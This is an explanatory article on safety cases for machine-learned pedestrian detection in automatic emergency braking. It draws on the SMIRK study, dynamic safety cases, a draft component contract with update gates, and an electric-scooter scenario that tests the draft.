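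Neither version of SMIRK meets all the requirements as written. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK with its anomaly detector did, but their test used a looser limit than the written requirement, as the last row shows. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, and this version had them in 2.3%. Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK meets this requirement but produces too many false detections.

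In the detailed results, the anomaly detector removed 307 of 330 false detections within 80 metres, but it also rejected 2,762 correct ones, all within 50 metres of the car. Most of these (2,546) were of a construction worker, the only adult male figure in the test images. The training images showed three adults in casual and business clothes, so the worker probably looked unfamiliar. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, presents SMIRK as an example of how to connect a safety case to a runtime monitor. The example is useful, but it also shows that a monitor can create the hazard that the rest of the system is meant to prevent, in this case a missed pedestrian.

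The team then tested the whole braking system in simulated drives. In all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK braked at the first possible moment, and it avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hit them at almost full speed. Both collisions count as passes because the requirement specifies only when the car must brake. Under a rule about distance, they would have counted as failures unless the team had explicitly excluded such encounters.

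The 93% threshold comes from an AMLAS example, and the four-second threshold comes from an earlier braking system. The team checked that both worked for SMIRK, but did not derive the 93% from an acceptable collision rate.

Borg and colleagues report other gaps. They tested only in simulation, where little varied except the clouds, and gave every pedestrian the same radar signature. The detector often missed people partly outside the image. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off within 10 metres. They expect the requirements would carry over to a real car, but the data and deployment work would change a great deal.

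### Keeping a safety case up to date

SMIRK's safety case covers one frozen model. For retrained components, Picardi and colleagues propose transfer assurance. Before the first release, engineers go through the safety case and build monitors for the assumptions that could fail in service. For example, a speech recogniser trained on adult voices needs a monitor that detects when a child is speaking. When a monitor raises an alarm, people assess how the change affects the safety case.

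The assessment may lead the company to collect new data, label a subclass separately or narrow the operating conditions. Picardi and colleagues say no guidance exists on choosing between these options. Their proposal covers only offline retraining.

A dynamic safety case links claims to operating data, so that confidence in a claim rises or falls while the system is in service. Ewen Denney and colleagues introduced the idea in 2015. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that an automated vehicle should always have a valid safety argument after deployment, which makes field data essential.

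Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) tested a dynamic safety case on a traffic-cone detector in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. One claim in the case was that the detector performs well enough. The initial evidence was a test in which it found 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.66%). During simulated drives, a program recorded a violation whenever the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones in a frame, and it updated confidence in the claim every ten frames.

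Simply adding the new results to the old ones would lower the success rate only from 95.66% to 95.55% if three of ten new frames were violations. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues therefore add a penalty that immediately turns some of the belief in the claim into disbelief. In their simulations, confidence dropped after violations and recovered slowly during good stretches. After a short night drive, much uncertainty remained because the program had processed too few frames.

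The program could count missed cones only because the simulator supplied their true positions, which a car on the road does not have. Picardi and colleagues suggest checking whether detections are physically consistent, since a real pedestrian cannot vanish or jump across the road between frames. But a detector that misses a child in every frame produces no such inconsistency.

An accident-free record can also mislead. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe "practical drift", the gradual relaxing of safeguards to improve performance. For example, operators of an aircraft that taxis by camera might allow larger deviations from the centre line to clear the runway faster. Nothing goes wrong at first, so the system seems safe while its safety margin shrinks. Denney and Pai therefore measure each safeguard separately, for instance by counting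 how often the perception system fails to disengage when it should. The equivalent for the braking camera would be counting late detections instead of waiting for collisions.

### A one-page draft for the braking camera

The specification below combines York's methods, the lessons of SMIRK and the research on contracts, update gates and revision. No standard prescribes it. The figure of 16 frames comes from the braking calculation for a car at 15 m/s, and the other figures are illustrative.

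| Entry | Draft | Tested methods or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed system rule | While moving, the car stays at least 1 m from anyone who is not inside a vehicle. It brakes needlessly at most once per 100,000 km. | Judgement, though tests can check both limits |
| Operating conditions | Daylight without fog or snow; speed up to 15 m/s; enough grip to brake at 6 m/s²; people moving at up to 15 km/h | Mostly judgement; tests can show where performance falls |
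| Component contract | Assumption: from 50 m away, the person is at least half visible and in the car's path or heading for it. Guarantee: at least one detection in the first 16 frames, in 9,999 of 10,000 approaches, in every listed condition. | Tested methods for deriving contracts, mostly in simulation; the failure rate is judgement |
| What may be learned, and from which data | Only the company changes the detector's parameters, and only between releases. Cars upload images when the detector, the radar or hard braking by the driver suggests a person. People label them under dated written rules. | Experiments support keeping old data to limit forgetting; the upload rules are judgement |
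| Update gate | A new version meets the contract in every condition on fresh data and stays within a set margin of every approved version. All tests share one error budget. | Tested statistics; the measures and margins are judgement |
| Runtime monitor with fallback | The monitor checks light, lens and grip, and compares radar tracks with camera detections. If an assumption fails, the car warns the driver. An unfamiliar image never cancels braking by itself. | Tested monitors for some conditions; the fallback is judgement |
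| Who may revise which entry | The company may add data and propose other changes. A regulator approves wider operating conditions, weaker limits and any change to the system rule. Reviewers check the whole set each time. | Judgement; simulations support statistical checks on revised rules |

The contract follows a form that Burton and Herd use for learned components in general:

P(guarantee holds, given that the assumptions hold) ≥ 0.9999

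A detector's failure rate weights each input by how often it occurs on the road. These weights are hard to measure, so a company usually estimates the rate by counting all its test samples equally. That estimate can become wrong even if the detector doesn't change.

The methods for contracts and update gates have the most experimental support, although much of it comes from simulation. Someone still has to choose the one-metre distance and the acceptable failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and be accountable for that choice. Experiments can't determine whether these figures are right, because that depends on how much risk and needless braking people will accept.

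The draft does not allow learning inside the car. Online learning would need an additional limit that holds whatever the parameters are, such as a shield, but a shield that depends on the detector's output cannot provide that limit.

### Electric scooters as a test

Suppose electric scooters become common in a city, and many riders cross roads at up to 25 km/h. The system rule still applies to them because they stand on a vehicle rather than inside one. If the rule had used the word "pedestrian", someone would first have had to decide whether that included scooter riders.

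The first problem is that the operating conditions only cover people moving at up to 15 km/h, the same limit as SMIRK's. A detector could therefore miss every faster rider without breaking the contract. The company cannot keep scooters off the road, so it has to either extend the contract or admit that it guarantees these riders no protection.

The contract covers slower riders, but the failure rate can rise as they become more common. Suppose the detector fails in 0.5 of every 10,000 approaches to people on foot and in 100 of every 10,000 approaches to riders. When riders make up 0.1% of encounters, the overall rate is 0.6 failures per 10,000, which is within the contract's limit of 1. When they make up 5%, the same detector fails about 5.5 times per 10,000 and breaks the contract.

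Extending the contract to 25 km/h can reveal a problem that retraining cannot fix. Suppose a car at 15 m/s and a rider at 25 km/h, or 6.9 m/s, approach the same point at right angles. At constant speeds, the angle between the car's direction and the rider stays the same until they collide:

arctan(6.9 ÷ 15) ≈ 25°

SMIRK's camera has a 45-degree view, or 22.5 degrees to each side. A camera like that would never capture the rider during the approach, though it would capture a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s, who would be only about 6 degrees off-center. Driving more slowly would not bring the rider into view, because the angle grows as the car's speed falls. The manufacturer would have to fit a wider camera or a second sensor.

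With a suitable camera, the company can start collecting images of riders. The upload rules help because radar tracks and hard braking by drivers can reveal riders the detector missed. The labelling rules must state whether a rider counts as a person and whether the box includes the scooter. Annotators may have labelled earlier riders as cyclists or not at all, so the company also has to relabel some old images.

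The update gate then needs a separate minimum for riders. Meeting it under the draft's limit takes roughly 30,000 or more failure-free approaches to riders. The new version must also still pass for people on foot, in case its performance with them has worsened.

Someone first has to notice the change. The monitor can reveal it by recording fast objects that the radar tracks but the camera does not report. An anomaly detector like SMIRK's might instead reject images of the riders as unfamiliar, as SMIRK's did with many test images of the construction worker, and the car might then fail to brake. The draft rules this out but causes more needless braking.

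The company can collect and relabel data without the regulator's approval. Raising the top speed the contract covers for people from 15 to 25 km/h widens the operating conditions, so the regulator has to approve it. The regulator must also decide what to do about cars already on the road whose cameras have too narrow a field of view. These cars could keep the old contract, but their owners should know that it does not cover fast riders.

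The scooters also show that the draft doesn't state how many unexplained radar tracks should trigger a review. If the number is too low, engineers will spend their time investigating plastic bags and stray dogs, and if it's too high, riders will go unprotected for longer. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists for a set number of observations, but someone still has to choose that number.

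### Cost and false confidence

A page like this is quick to write but takes a lot of work to support with evidence. SMIRK took a two-year project, even though it covered only one pedestrian at a time on an otherwise empty road. The project's industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. A company selling cars could not do that, because investigators need to know who accepted each risk.

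Dynamic safety cases require continuing work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists three difficulties: operating data produces too much evidence, arguments are hard to revise automatically when behaviour changes, and there are no common standards.

A complete form can also create false confidence. SMIRK had all 34 documents, two formal inspections and independent testing, and the limit still changed from 1% to 3% between the requirement and the test. A company can prevent that mistake by storing each limit in one place and having the test program read it from there. It can also submit deliberately faulty detectors to its own gate, such as one that misses every construction worker, and check that the gate rejects them. Neither measure would reveal a group of road users that nobody thought to include, so outsiders should also look for missing groups.

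The main alternative to this work is to narrow the operating conditions. That leaves fewer combinations to test, and Borg and colleagues chose minimal operating conditions so that they could complete a safety case. Narrow conditions suit a robotaxi company, which can keep its cars off certain streets or stop them in fog.

Switching the function off outside the guaranteed conditions suits automatic emergency braking less well, because the driver carries on without it. A detector that finds only a quarter of the people in fog can still prevent some collisions, as long as it rarely causes needless braking. The company could therefore leave the function on outside the guaranteed conditions and tell drivers that they cannot rely on it there. Whether this is safer depends on how drivers respond to the warning, which the company would have to measure separately.
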